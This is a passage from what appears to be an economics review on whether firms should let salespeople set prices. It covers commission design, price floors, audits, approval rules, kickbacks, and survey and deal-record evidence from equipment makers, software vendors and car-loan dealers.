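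At the 5% commission, the range with a gap would earn 23.01, more than either policy, because it discourages low guesses without taking away much of the reward for learning. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) describes a related result that Dezső Szalay found in 2005. A principal can encourage an agent to acquire information by removing intermediate options, even if the two would agree on the right decision once they had the information. In the model of *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), forbidding an option also makes the agent learn more, but the principal loses more when the forbidden option turns out to be the right one, so leaving every option open is always among the best policies.

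Other theories predict the opposite link between commission and authority. In Joseph's model, a price floor increases effort because the effort goes into choosing whom to visit. The best commission is therefore higher when authority is narrower. In *The Impatient Salesperson and the Delegation of Pricing Authority*, Lazear argues that the salesperson wants a lower price than the owner does, because the owner keeps an unsold good while the salesperson gets nothing. Lazear concludes that owners are reluctant to delegate pricing even to better-informed salespeople, and that salespeople given pricing authority are more likely to be on a straight salary. Lo and colleagues' own survey of 261 equipment makers supports their prediction, but the disagreement is partly about what selling effort achieves, which may well differ between industries.

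Their model also implies that experienced and skilled salespeople should have more authority, since they learn buyers' limits more often. Salespeople should have less authority when technology or industry demand changes rapidly, because their past experience becomes less useful and, Lo and colleagues argue, headquarters can follow such trends better. Greater variety among buyers has a less clear effect, because it makes knowledge more valuable but also changes how strongly a floor affects effort. In most of their simulations, more variety led to wider authority, with exceptions over small ranges.

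The analysis so far assumes a flat revenue commission. *Price Delegation with Learning Agents* shows that, when the salesperson has to work to learn the buyer's limit, other contracts can bring the firm's profit as close as it likes to what it would earn if it controlled both her learning and her pricing. Her pay is never negative under these contracts. Under reasonable assumptions, they pay a commission that rises more than proportionally with revenue, up to a cap. In the small market, a simple formula of the same general shape, without the cap, would pay nothing on the first 30 of the price and 10% of the rest. With a known cost of 30, that is a commission on margin. Equipment makers whose costs vary from one customised machine to the next would find it much harder to decide where the commission should start.

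### Delegation between rivals

In Bhardwaj's *Delegating Pricing Decisions*, the case for delegation is that an inflated "virtual" cost keeps rivals' prices high. This does not depend on private information, since each firm and its salesperson know the same things about the market. Neither firm can see the other's contract, so each needs some other reason to expect its rival to price high.

That reason is the salesperson's dislike of risk. In the version of the game that Ham analyses, she keeps the difference between the price and the quoted cost on every unit. At a price of 80 and a quoted cost of 30, she earns 500 less if she sells ten fewer units than expected. If the firm quotes a cost of 40, she earns only 400 less. The firm has to compensate her for bearing risk, so it has a reason of its own to quote more than the true cost. The rival can work this out without seeing the contract,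 so it expects higher prices.

For any given quoted cost, a salesperson's dislike of risk makes her charge less, but the inflated cost raises her price by more than this. Bhardwaj also finds that a cruder pay plan, in which the firm can adjust only the quoted cost, can be more profitable. A firm that can also adjust the commission rate pays its salesperson less for bearing risk, but prices are then lower. Under intense price competition, the firm loses more from the lower prices than it saves on pay. Firms that compete mainly through selling effort keep control of prices because this makes competition in effort less intense.

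Ham objects to how Bhardwaj measures price competition. In Bhardwaj's demand function, a single number governs how much a firm's sales rise when its rival charges more, and raising that number also raises total demand. Suppose each firm sells 100 units, minus its own price, plus a fraction of its rival's price, and both charge 50. If the fraction is 0.2, they sell 120 units between them. If it is 0.6, they sell 160. Because total demand rises too, what Bhardwaj calls more intense competition leads to higher prices instead of lower ones. Ham builds a demand function that separates the two effects and still finds that firms should delegate when their products are close substitutes. But in Ham's laboratory experiment, where participants' earnings depended on their decisions, central pricing prevailed even where theory predicted delegation.

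Mishra and Prasad (2005) replied to Bhardwaj by showing that the two arrangements earn the same when information is equal. They concluded that managers should concentrate on designing the pay plan and needn't worry about who sets the price. According to Ham, their plans include a commission on price as well as the usual salary and commission. Mishra and Prasad's result doesn't cover Bhardwaj's model, which restricts both what contracts can contain and who can observe them. Those restrictions seem closer to practice, since the equipment makers that Lo and colleagues studied mostly pay a salary and a flat share of revenue, although Bhardwaj's model pays commission on margin instead.

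A price floor also assumes that the seller wants to charge too little. *Upstream conduct and price authority with competing organizations* (Andreu, Neven and colleagues, 2023) studies distributors who bear selling costs that the manufacturer cannot verify or reimburse. They want to charge more than the manufacturer would like, so a manufacturer acting alone sets a maximum price. The conflict grows as the rival products become closer substitutes, because each manufacturer then wants to cut its price while its distributor still wants to recover its selling costs.

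Manufacturers that coordinate want the monopoly price, and the price limit that achieves it depends on the distributors' selling costs. In Andreu and colleagues' model, with average demand and products halfway between unrelated and identical, two manufacturers would each want a price of 0.33 if they acted separately and 0.50 if they coordinated. Distributors with a selling cost of 0.10 per unit would charge 0.40, so separate manufacturers would want a cap to lower the price, while a cartel would want a floor to raise it. If the selling cost were 0.25, distributors would charge the cartel's preferred price of 0.50 without any limit.

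## Theory: approvals, audits and collusion with the buyer

A price floor blocks every sale below it, including those the firm would approve if it knew what the salesperson knows. But the firm can often observe some evidence of the buyer's willingness to pay, such as a rival's quote, or pay someone to investigate the deal.

### Evidence that belongs in the contract

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when imperfect evidence of this kind should affect pay. Under what economists call the informativeness principle, a further signal improves the contract if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that can't be inferred from the result alone.

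Suppose a salesperson can either bargain hard or give way at once, and headquarters sees only that a packaging machine sold for $45,000. One buyer in three holds a rival's quotation at that price and will pay no more, whatever she does. Of the other buyers, 10% end up paying $45,000 if she bargains hard and 70% if she gives way. Across all buyers, she sells at the low price 40% of the time if she bargains hard and 80% of the time if she gives way, so the price alone is weak evidence that she gave way. If the firm learns that the buyer had no quotation, the evidence is much stronger, because the low price is then seven times as likely when she gives way as when she bargains hard, whereas with a quotation it is equally likely in both cases.

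Pay in Holmström's model follows these ratios. The firm should pay the salesperson less for a $45,000 contract if there was no rival quotation, and should not penalise her if there was one. She does not control what rivals quote, and a common accounting rule holds that pay should depend only on what the employee controls. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, interprets that rule to mean that firms should use the most informative measure available, which often means using outside events to filter out luck. Colleagues' discounts in the same month could also help filter out luck, although comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead them to collude.

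In Holmström's insurance example, precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, so the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions taken. The insurer should therefore charge the same deductible for any burglary, whatever the size of the loss.

The 1979 proof covers even very noisy signals, provided they cost nothing to collect and use. Except in unusual cases, it also holds when the agent learns something about the job after signing the contract, as a salesperson does when she meets the buyer. It does not establish how much a signal is worth, and it assumes that pay can still be adjusted in response. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) show in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* that an informative signal can be worthless when pay cannot fall below zero. If a salesperson earns nothing on a sale at the price floor, evidence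 that she conceded too early cannot reduce her commission on that sale.

### How often to check

Evidence usually costs money, so checking every claim would be expensive, and a firm rarely needs to do it. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, introduced a model in which only one party knows the facts unless somebody pays to verify them.

For example, the salesperson who earns 10% of margin and counts a week of further meetings as a $500 cost has a buyer who would pay $47,000. Holding out for that price earns her a $1,700 commission, or $1,200 after that cost. Falsely reporting that the buyer will go no higher than $45,000 earns her $1,500 at once. If an audit always exposes a false report and costs her the commission, her expected commission from lying is $1,500 × (1 − τ), where τ is the share of $45,000 contracts that the firm audits.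 She tells the truth when this is no more than $1,200, so auditing 20% of these contracts is enough. If each audit costs $400, the firm spends an average of $80 on audits per $45,000 contract.

With a further penalty *P* on top of the lost commission, the necessary rate becomes

τ = 300 / (1,500 + P)

A penalty of $1,500 halves the required chance of a check to 10%, and one of $13,500 reduces it to 2%. Holmström's 1979 paper notes that if a check reveals exactly what the agent did and penalties can be high, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough.

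Real audits make mistakes. If they catch only half of all false reports, they have to happen twice as often. If they wrongly condemn one in ten of the honest salespeople they check, each genuine $45,000 sale costs the salesperson an average of $30, whatever the value of *P*. But at a 20% audit rate this comes as an occasional loss of $1,500, and at 2% as a very rare loss of $15,000. Few employees would accept the second arrangement without higher pay. Mistakes are also likely, because an auditor can read emails and ask for the rival's quotation but can't look up what the buyer would have paid.

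A second difficulty is that the firm has to keep auditing. If the 20% rate works, every report is honest and the audits find nothing, so a manager with a budget to meet will want to stop them. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, observes that a costly audit is no longer in the principal's interest once the agent has reported, and that outsiders can hardly check whether the principal is following a random audit policy.

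The firm can also ask the salesperson for proof. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof*, study a principal and an agent who divide a sum. Only the agent knows its size, but each can spend effort to prove it. In the best scheme for the principal, the agent earns a reward for supplying proof. This reduces the need for audits and makes honesty more attractive, since an agent who lies about the sum would not want to prove its true size. The principal audits more often when the agent declares a smaller sum, but never with certainty. In a pricing version of this scheme, a salesperson would earn a little more for attaching the rival's quotation to her report, and the firm would audit the deepest discounts most often.

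### Approval on request

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, examine when it is best to let an agent act alone up to a limit and require approval beyond it. They mention salespeople's discounts as one application. Their model does not include pay. It assumes that the agent wants a higher action than the principal does, such as a larger discount, and that the principal can verify the facts at a cost.

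Suppose buyers need discounts spread evenly between 0 and 10% of list price, and the salesperson always wants to give 2 percentage points more than necessary. Each side's loss is half the square of the gap between the actual discount and the one it wants. Without checks, the firm's best limit on the discounts she may grant alone is 8%. If each check adds 0.5 to the firm's loss and nothing to the salesperson's, the best limit drops to 1%, and the firm grants exactly the necessary discount to any buyer whom a check shows to need more than 2%. The firm's average loss, including the checks, falls from 1.47 to 0.43. When checks add little to the firm's loss, it therefore lets the salesperson do less alone, but buyers who need a large discount are more likely to get it.

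Halac and Yared prove that when checks are cheap enough, the best rule is to set a discount limit and require approval above it. They also prove that checking every case is never best, however cheap checks become, because giving a small fixed discount to buyers who need almost none costs the firm less than even a cheap check.

When checks are more expensive, the firm may do better checking only middling discounts and leaving the largest unchecked. To stop salespeople from claiming the largest, it must then make the unchecked discount so large that even they would prefer a check. A manager who could revise the terms after learning the facts would not keep to them. When the firm cannot commit to such terms, Halac and Yared find that the ordinary rule, which lets salespeople choose freely below a limit and requires approval above it, is best whenever checking is worthwhile at all.

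### Lobbying as a test

A request for approval can be informative even if the manager cannot check it. In *Why Do Salespeople Spend So Much Time Lobbying for Low Prices?*, Duncan Simester and Juanjuan Zhang (2014) argue that business-to-business firms tolerate salespeople spending hours lobbying their own employer for price cuts, time they could spend with customers, because the lobbying helps the firm get honest information about demand.

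In a simplified example, a product costs nothing to supply, half its buyers would pay 90, and the other half would pay 60. The salesperson earns 10% of revenue. Selling at 90 takes persuasion that costs her 5, while selling at 60 takes none. With a buyer who would pay 90, she nets 4 at the high price and 6 at the low one, so she always asks for a discount if every request is granted at no cost to her.

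If each request costs her 3 in meetings and paperwork, a false request nets her 3, compared with 4 from selling at 90, so she sells at 90. With a buyer who would pay only 60, she still asks, because 3 is better than no sale. Any cost between 2 and 6 leads her to ask only for the buyer who would pay 60, even if nobody reads the paperwork. After commission, the firm keeps an average of 67.5 per buyer, compared with 54 if requests are free and always granted.

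The firm could instead pay her 2 more for each sale at 90. She would then have no reason to ask for an unnecessary discount, and nobody would waste time, but the firm would keep only 66.5. The firm keeps more with lobbying here because the salesperson bears its cost. If the firm can lower her salary until she is no better off than in another job, it does better with the extra commission, keeping 72.5 compared with 71 under lobbying. The argument for lobbying is therefore strongest where salaries are hard to cut.

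This mechanism needs enough time for the salesperson to report back before the firm settles the price. Kräkel and Schöttner (2020) point out in *Delegating Pricing Authority to Sales Agents* that Simester and Zhang have in mind long sales to large customers, where there is time for this. Kräkel and Schöttner study sales that close without such a report, and add the possibility that the buyer pays the salesperson for a discount.

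### Kickbacks from the buyer

Kräkel and Schöttner recount that in 2008 several employees of Volkswagen Financial Services were accused of selling used cars to dealerships below market price in return for bribes. A kickback can also be a tip, a favour or, if the seller's employer monitors customer ratings, a good rating.

In their model the salesperson first searches for a buyer, then learns whether the buyer would pay a high price pH or only a low price pL. A buyer who would pay pH, and knows that she may charge pL, offers her a share *b* of the price cut. She can accept, or refuse and bear a cost *k* from the argument that follows. She refuses only if

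extra pay for the high price ≥ b × (pH − pL) + k

With prices of 90 and 60, a share of 0.2 and an argument that costs her 3, the extra pay has to be at least 9, with 6 to replace the kickback and 3 to cover the argument. The firm can do best by paying nothing for a sale at 60, since any commission on the low price makes the kickback more tempting.

The firm can pay this premium, fix the price at 90 and lose the buyers who would pay only 60, or let the collusion happen. Under the formulas in the working-paper version of their article, the best choice in this example is as follows, provided that 1% more search effort raises the chance of finding a buyer by at least 0.2%:

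| Cost of refusing (*k*) | Buyers who would pay 90 | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fewer than 95% | Allow both prices and pay enough to prevent kickbacks |
| 3 | More than 95% | Fix the price at 90 |
| 30 | Fewer than 71% | Allow both prices and tolerate kickbacks |
| 30 | More than 71% | Fix the price at 90 |

Prevention is cheap in the upper half of the table because the firm has to pay for search anyway. If it pays the necessary reward only for sales at 90, the same money that motivates search also makes the kickback unattractive, and only the 3 for arguing is an extra cost. Where buyers turn up without search, the whole 9 is an extra cost, and the firm should fix the price if more than 87% of buyers would pay 90. Kräkel and Schöttner therefore expect firms to delegate more to field salespeople, whose effort they can't observe, than to office staff who sell by telephone.

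If refusing a kickback costs the salesperson 30, the firm must pay her an extra 36 to turn it down, but the higher price brings in only 30 more. The firm does better to tolerate kickbacks, selling to everyone at 60 and letting the kickbacks make up part of her pay. She searches harder because a buyer might offer one, so the firm can pay a lower commission. The firm also prefers this to fixing the price at 60 itself, which would remove the kickbacks and their effect on search.

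This result depends on what the salesperson's effort achieves. If buyers come to the firm unprompted and her job is to make them want the product more, toleration is never better than a fixed price. The result also leaves out the harm to the firm's reputation and the effect on honest colleagues who find out. The published abstract of *Delegating Pricing Authority to Sales Agents* puts more weight on preventing collusion, which it says typically requires the firm to restrict the salesperson's authority so that she cannot sell to the least willing buyers, much as a price floor does.

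Audits reduce the premium. If the firm detects a share τ of kickbacks and confiscates them, and a sale at 60 earns no commission, the extra pay for the high price need only be

(1 − τ) × b × (pH − pL) + k

which is 6 instead of 9 when the firm detects half. Even perfect detection leaves the 3 for the argument. And if pay for search already exceeds 9, detection adds nothing, because the salesperson would refuse the kickback anyway.

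### Before the sale or afterwards

Approval can stop a bad discount, whereas a later review can only change what the salesperson earns from it. But approval takes time. The food company's offer of $43,000 for the packaging machine would leave a margin of $13,000. Suppose one buyer in ten leaves while the manager decides, and a refusal either raises the price to $45,000 or leaves it at $43,000. Refusals then have to raise the price on at least 72% of the remaining deals for the firm to break even. That is hard for a manager who knows the buyer mainly through the salesperson. When a standardised product is sold in one conversation, there is no time for approval.

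A single $45,000 contract is weak evidence about the salesperson, but a review can consider ten contracts together, which are much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a salesperson who bargains hard would sell at least eight of ten machines at $45,000 only about 1% of the time, compared with 68% for one who gives way. The buyer's next order may also show what it was willing to pay. Holmström's principle covers evidence that arrives late, so a firm can hold back part of the commission until it has some of that evidence.

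Salespeople can game both approvals and audits. One who expects her manager to split the difference will ask for $41,000 to get $43,000, and buyers who learn that a manager can approve more will insist that she ask. If discounts are audited, she can keep each one just below the level that triggers an audit, or collect a letter from the buyer about a rival's offer. The buyer has no reason to contradict her because it benefits from the discount too. The threat of an audit also weakens as she nears the end of her employment, unless the firm still holds some of her pay.

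## Surveys of firms that delegate pricing

Firms in the same trade often differ in how much pricing authority they give salespeople. In 1977, Stephenson, Cron and Frazier surveyed wholesalers of medical supplies and equipment. Phillips and colleagues report that 29% of the firms that replied had fixed prices, 48% let salespeople discount within limits, and 23% set no limits. Hansen, Joseph and Krafft (2008) surveyed several industries and, according to Ham, found that roughly half the firms delegated pricing.

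Phillips and colleagues also cite two surveys of lending. In 2010, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman reported that major European banks used local discretion for more than 50% of their unsecured loans and more than 70% of their secured ones. In a 2011 survey, the share was 30–40% for unsecured loans and credit lines at major Canadian banks. These figures are shares of loans, so they don't show how many banks allow discretion or how large the adjustments are.

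Some pricing authority seems to be normal in industrial equipment sales. Every salesperson in the survey by Lo and colleagues could take at least 5% off the list price without asking. The average limit was 14% and the highest was 30%, so the packaging firm's 10% limit is slightly strict.

### Authority and profit

Stephenson, Cron and Frazier chose an industry that paid commission on margin, where Weinberg's result favours delegation. Joseph reports that the firms that gave salespeople the least pricing authority nevertheless had the highest gross margins, even after subtracting salespeople's pay. Phillips and colleagues add that the firms that gave the most discretion had the lowest sales and profits. The sample was small. If the percentages above apply to all 108 firms, only about 25 set no limits.

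Sales managers said that salespeople with pricing authority discount because it is easier than selling, an explanation Joseph later built into a model. Buyers may also bargain harder when they know the salesperson can lower the price, so this authority may cost the firm money even when the salesperson is diligent. Joseph quotes an old purchasing maxim from the 1979 article that advises buyers to find out whether the salesperson can reduce the price and, if so, to insist on a reduction.

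Ham objects that the 1979 analysis did not control for other differences between firms, and that the firms had chosen how much to delegate. Ham also suspects pay might explain the result, since most companies pay commission on revenue. That explanation looks weaker if, as Joseph says, commissions in this industry depended on gross margin.

Frenzen, Hansen and colleagues (2010), in *Delegation of pricing authority to the sales force*, found that delegation had a positive effect on performance among 181 German makers of industrial machinery and electrical equipment. The effect was stronger where the market was uncertain and where salespeople knew more about customers than their managers did. Most of the theory predicts that delegation will be profitable under the second condition.

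Homburg, Jensen and Hahn's *How to Organize Pricing?* reports a third pattern, in which profitability first rises with delegation and then falls. According to Homburg and Hahn's *The Performance Impact of the Organization of Pricing in B2B Firms* (2012), heads of sales and other executives at 338 suppliers to businesses answered a questionnaire for the study. The researchers matched the answers to independent profit figures for 124 of the firms and to sales growth for 187, so executives could not improve the result by exaggerating their profits.

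Sales growth, unlike profit, kept rising with delegation, so a firm that judged its policy by growth alone would give salespeople more authority than the most profitable firms do. The best level of authority is still unclear, because the executives rated their agreement with statements such as "the sales force has much freedom to decide setting of discounts", and a medium score on that scale can't be converted into a specific discount limit such as 10% or 15%.

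Homburg and Hahn also report that delegation hurt profit less in firms that emphasised margin-based incentives. This fits the small market, where a seller on margin commission needs no price floor. But the medical suppliers also paid on margin, and those that delegated the most authority still did worst, so paying commission on margin may not be enough.

Executives who were asked to divide 100 points of influence over discount and bonus terms gave an average of 70 to sales, 17 to marketing and 13 to finance. Firms that spread influence over pricing strategy more evenly across the three departments were more profitable, and delegation worked better at those firms. Homburg and Hahn attribute this to checks and balances between departments.

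### Which salespeople get more authority

Lo and colleagues studied what determines the limit. They telephoned 1,470 sales managers at equipment makers with sales above $100 million, and 869 said their firm used its own sales force. They mailed questionnaires to these 869 managers and received 261 usable replies. Each manager picked a customer who had bought in fiscal year 2005 and answered questions about the salesperson who made the sale. The salespeople varied widely in tenure, which suggests that managers did not just choose their most senior people.

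The managers stated the largest percentage discount the salesperson could offer without consulting a supervisor. This measure is firmer than a rating of how free salespeople are. Ghosh, Lafontaine and Lo (2013), in *Delegation and Performance Pay*, an earlier version of the study, point out that the studies by Frenzen and colleagues and by Hansen, Joseph and Krafft had relied on perceptions. Lo and colleagues calculated each salesperson's commission rate by dividing variable pay by the revenue generated. The rate averaged 2.39%.

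The table gives the estimated difference in the discount limit, in percentage points, when one factor changes and the others stay the same. The estimates also control for base salary, firm size, reputation and industry. A "step" is one point on a seven-point scale of agreement. The last column uses a statistical correction explained below.

| Difference between salespeople or firms | Ordinary regression | With the correction |
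|---|---|---|
| Commission rate one percentage point higher | +2.46 | +2.87 |
| Twice as long with the firm | +1.50 | +1.54 |
| Skill one step higher, as rated by the manager | +0.67 | +0.59 |
| One more competitor | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Supervision one step harder | +1.02 | +1.05 |
| Products become obsolete faster, by one step | −0.88 | −0.85 |
| Industry demand one step less predictable | −0.44 | −0.41 |
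| Customers' uses more varied, by one step | +0.17 | +0.15 |

The 2.87 means that a firm paying 4% commission instead of 3% would let a salesperson discount by, for example, 12.87% instead of 10%. The packaging machine's price floor would then fall from $45,000 to $43,565. One percentage point is a large difference in commission for this industry, where the highest rate in the sample was 5.16%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 5.7, compared with 1.7 to 3.2 for the ordinary regression.

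The result counts against Joseph's opposite prediction for equipment makers, although Joseph's salespeople earn commission on margin and these earn it on revenue.

Salespeople with longer tenure and greater skill tended to have wider limits, as Lo and colleagues' theory predicts. Around the average tenure of four years, one more year was associated with limits about 0.55 points wider. *The delegation of pricing authority to business-to-business sales teams*, from the Institute for Market-Oriented Management (IMU) at the University of Mannheim, draws on 52 expert interviews and a survey of 306 sales managers. It reports a related finding that signals such as technical competence can show that salespeople need and can handle more autonomy.

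The evidence on varied customers is weak. Their effect is too small to distinguish from zero after controlling for how hard salespeople are to supervise. This is partly because firms with varied customers also tend to find supervision difficult.

Competition had a clearer effect: having ten competitors instead of five added about 1.5 points. Managers said rivals force them to respond faster to each customer's situation. A salesperson with a tight limit has to ask permission more often, and a buyer with several other quotes may not wait.

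Salespeople had less authority where technology changed quickly or industry demand was hard to predict. This seems to conflict with Frenzen and colleagues' finding that delegation is more beneficial in uncertain markets, but the two findings may concern different kinds of uncertainty. A salesperson's effort can often reduce uncertainty about a particular customer or local rival, but it does little to reduce uncertainty about industry demand or how quickly technology will become obsolete.

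### Whether commission causes authority

Lo and colleagues argue that pay influences authority more than authority influences pay. An equipment maker usually has one pay plan for a whole sales group, while managers set each salesperson's discount limit individually and may change it later. Even so, something the survey did not measure could raise both pay and authority. For instance, a firm with excellent training might use high commissions to attract ambitious people and also trust them with wide discount limits.

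The correction in the last column of the table uses an instrument, a variable related to the commission rate but with no other connection to authority. If the instrument is valid, researchers can estimate the effect of commission from only the pay differences it predicts, which excludes the influence of training and other hidden factors.

Lo and colleagues use the salesperson's risk aversion as their instrument. People who dislike uncertain income tend to work for lower commissions and more salary. The managers rated how strongly they agreed that the salesperson would give up some of the highest possible variable pay for a steadier income. Each step up this scale was associated with a commission rate 0.15 percentage points lower, a link strong enough to pass the usual statistical test.

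The estimate is vulnerable because risk aversion may affect authority directly. A cautious salesperson is more likely to give in early to secure a sale, so a sensible manager might set a tighter limit whatever the commission. Frenzen and colleagues found less delegation where salespeople were more risk averse, though lower commissions could also explain that pattern. Even a small direct effect would be enough to undermine the estimate. If each step of risk aversion directly lowered the discount limit by about 0.43 percentage points, half the figure for one step of faster obsolescence, that effect would account for the whole 2.87.

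The measure of risk aversion is also weak because it relies on one question, answered only by the salesperson's supervising manager. A manager who thinks a salesperson is timid may both rate that person as risk averse and allow them less freedom on price.

Lo and colleagues also tested for hidden factors distorting the ordinary regression and found no sign of them. But the test assumes that the instrument is valid, so it cannot answer this objection. The survey is good evidence that higher commissions and wider pricing authority go together in this industry, but much weaker evidence that one causes the other.

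### How managers explain pay and supervision

Before the survey, the researchers interviewed sales managers at 16 firms for about three hours each. The managers argued that salespeople would distrust margin figures, and they also explained why the commission rate stays the same however much someone sells. Equipment buyers decide how many machines they need before they ask for quotations, so a salesperson hoping to earn a higher rate could not persuade them to buy more.

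When supervisors step in over repeated large discounts, they suggest better ways to handle such negotiations, sometimes with training exercises. The managers described this as counselling. Occasionally a firm also changes the salesperson's limit, but Lo and colleagues expect this to be disruptive because most of these salespeople stay for years.

The managers' belief that revenue commission curbs discounting looks doubtful. At the average rate of 2.39%, selling the packaging machine for $45,000 instead of $47,000 costs the salesperson $48 and the firm nearly $2,000. Supervision and the discount limit therefore probably do more to limit discounts. The survey can't be used to test this because it recorded the discounts salespeople were allowed to give, not the ones they gave.

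Managers gave more pricing authority to salespeople whose activities they found harder to supervise, but commission rates for these salespeople were no higher. Frenzen and colleagues also found more delegation where effort was harder to monitor. Lo and colleagues suggest that a manager who can't tell whether a price cut is justified gains little by insisting on approving it. Similarly, in Halac and Yared's model, a higher cost of checking makes it worthwhile to let the agent decide more cases alone.

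Holmström and Milgrom expected firms to rely more on constraints where performance is hard to assess, which seems to conflict with the survey's finding. But the survey question was about supervising salespeople's activities, and an equipment maker can precisely measure the revenue a salesperson brings in without knowing how they spent the week.

### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys disagree partly because they measure pricing authority differently. Stephenson, Cron and Frazier sorted firms into three groups, Homburg and colleagues used a scale of agreement, and Lo and colleagues recorded a percentage. Even percentages are hard to compare across firms. A 10% discount leaves most of the margin on the packaging machine intact, but it would eliminate the margin on a product whose cost is 90% of its list price. A firm can also raise its list price and widen the permitted discount without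 changing the lowest price a salesperson may accept.

The inverted U could reconcile the findings of Frenzen and colleagues with those of Homburg and colleagues. If most of the 181 machinery and electrical firms gave their salespeople little authority, they would be on the rising part of the curve, where more delegation goes with better results. The medical supplier results are harder to reconcile, because under an inverted U the firms that gave limited authority should have done better than those that gave none.

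Self-reports add further error. A head of sales may describe the sales force as free to set discounts while the salespeople feel closely watched, and managers who are dissatisfied with their discounting policy may be less likely to return a questionnaire. Ham raises both objections, measurement error and response bias, to the 1979 survey. Homburg and colleagues used independent accounts, which solve the problem for profits but not for the measure of delegation.

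Firms also choose how much to delegate, often for reasons that affect profit directly. Suppose that delegation adds 2 percentage points to any firm's profit as a share of sales, and that without it firms with few rivals earn 20% and firms with many rivals earn 12%. The two groups are the same size, but 30% of the firms with few rivals delegate, compared with 70% of those with many. The delegating firms then earn 16.4% on average and the others 17.6%. A survey would find lower average profit among the firms that delegate, even though delegation raised the profit of each of them.

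Lo and colleagues' results support this concern, since equipment makers with more competitors did give salespeople more authority. But equipment makers also gave more authority to skilled and experienced salespeople, who would probably earn the firm more under any pricing policy, and this would make delegation look better than it is. A survey that compares firms at one point in time could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of delegation, depending on which difference matters more in the industry.

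## Sales and loan records

Records of individual deals avoid some of these problems, because they come from a single firm and show the prices that salespeople actually charged.

### Software deals at the end of the quarter

Larkin studied 7,912 deals that a leading vendor of business software closed over 28 quarters. Kwak (2014) reports in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that 412 salespeople made these sales. The average deal was worth about $350,000, and the average discount was over 30%.

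The vendor's commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) describes a typical quarterly schedule, which pays 2% to someone who sells $100,000 of software, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and up to 25% at $8 million. Suppose the 2% rate applies to the first $500,000 of a quarter's sales and the 8% rate to sales just above $1 million. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million this quarter is negotiating a $350,000 deal. She earns $28,000 if the customer signs before the quarter ends, but only $7,000 if it signs a week later and she sells little else next quarter. A further 10% discount to get the signature now would cost her $2,800 in commission and the vendor $35,000 in revenue. She would earn more by closing now at any price above $87,500 than by waiting for the full $350,000.

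A salesperson having a poor quarter may want to save a deal for a quarter in which it would earn a higher commission rate, and may offer the customer a discount for waiting. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* cites figures from Larkin's work in which 75% of sales fell on the last day of the quarter and 5% on the first.

Customers' own budgets and deadlines, rather than gaming, could also explain that pattern, so Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing each deal one quarter earlier or later. On the same day, one salesperson might lose $21,000 by waiting while a colleague would gain. Larkin found significantly lower prices in quarters when the salesperson had a financial reason to close.

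Larkin reports, based on several robustness checks, that price discrimination by the vendor does not explain the effect. The vendor might have wanted this pattern, since a firm can profit from charging full price to customers in a hurry and saving discounts for those willing to wait until the last week. But discounts under such a policy would depend on the customer and the date, not on the salesperson's own place in the pay schedule.

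A reader with 25 years in the industry offered another explanation in a comment on Kwak's post. The reader wrote that managers chasing quarterly targets push everyone to close, and that a salesperson could rarely give a 30% discount without their approval. General pressure would not make prices follow each salesperson's commission, unless managers press hardest on the people having their best quarters. But the comment does point to a problem with relying on managers to approve discounts, since a manager whose own bonus depends on quarterly targets has little reason to refuse.

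Larkin estimates the loss at 6–8% of revenue, about as much as the vendor spent on commissions. With deals averaging $350,000, that is roughly $24–32 million a year, nearly all of it lost profit because software costs so little to supply.

The pay plan may still have been worthwhile. Kwak suggests that it could make salespeople work hard enough to cover the loss, and cites Larkin's idea that it attracts overconfident people who work harder than their likely commissions justify. Managers said they needed it to keep their best salespeople. The sales records can't show whether the plan was worthwhile, because they include no comparable group of salespeople on a flat commission.

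### Car dealers who could adjust the rate

Phillips and colleagues used records from an American lender that offered car loans only through dealers. A dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders, and each one willing to lend replies with an interest rate, which is the price of the loan. The dealer then quotes the buyer its own rate and profits from any difference. This lender let dealers add up to 2 percentage points to its rate. Dealers could also go below the lender's rate and take a loss on the loan to sell the car.

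The data cover 2,138,691 approved applications over several years starting in January 2009, including the 31% where the borrower turned down the loan. The analysis of discretion uses only the 43% of loans without a manufacturer-subsidised rate, because dealers had very little authority over subsidised loans. Dealers raised the lender's rate on 41.5% of the unsubsidised loans and lowered it on 19%.

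To estimate the value of this discretion, Phillips and colleagues needed to know how borrowers respond to price, but simply comparing acceptance rates at different interest rates would be misleading. Suppose keen borrowers accept 90% of offers at 7% interest and 80% at 9%, while other borrowers accept 60% at 7% and 40% at 9%. A dealer who can tell them apart charges the keen borrowers 9% and the others 7%. In the records, 80% of borrowers then accept at the high rate and only 60% at the low one, which wrongly suggests that higher rates make borrowers more likely to accept.

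They first predicted each rate from facts such as the borrower's credit score, the loan, the car and the dealer, together with the average rate on similar loans in other regions that month. That average reflects the lender's costs but should not depend on how keen this borrower is. The prediction accounted for 79% of the variation in rates, and they treated the remainder as mostly the dealer's own adjustment. They then estimated the chance of acceptance from both the rate and the adjustment. If dealers add more to the rate when they sense a keen borrower, including the adjustment accounts for that keenness, so the estimated effect of the rate is the effect of price alone.

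For the least risky borrowers, the simple model implied that a 10% increase in the rate, say from 6% to 6.6%, would reduce acceptances by 3.8%, but the corrected figure was 11%. When Phillips and colleagues used the simple model to choose the most profitable rates, the rates averaged around 30%. A firm that trains a pricing program on its own salespeople's records could also underestimate how many sales it would lose by raising prices.

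They then calculated the profit at several alternative sets of rates:

| Rates | Average rate | Share accepting | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole period* | | | |
| Dealers' actual rates | 8.25% | 77.9% | $2,888 |
| Predicted rates, without dealers' adjustments | 7.80% | 77.6% | $2,562 |
| Lender's own rates | 7.91% | 75.6% | $2,632 |
| *Last 12 months* | | | |
| Dealers' actual rates | 6.75% | 82.1% | $2,626 |
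| Optimised central rates | 7.72% | 78.1% | $3,150 |
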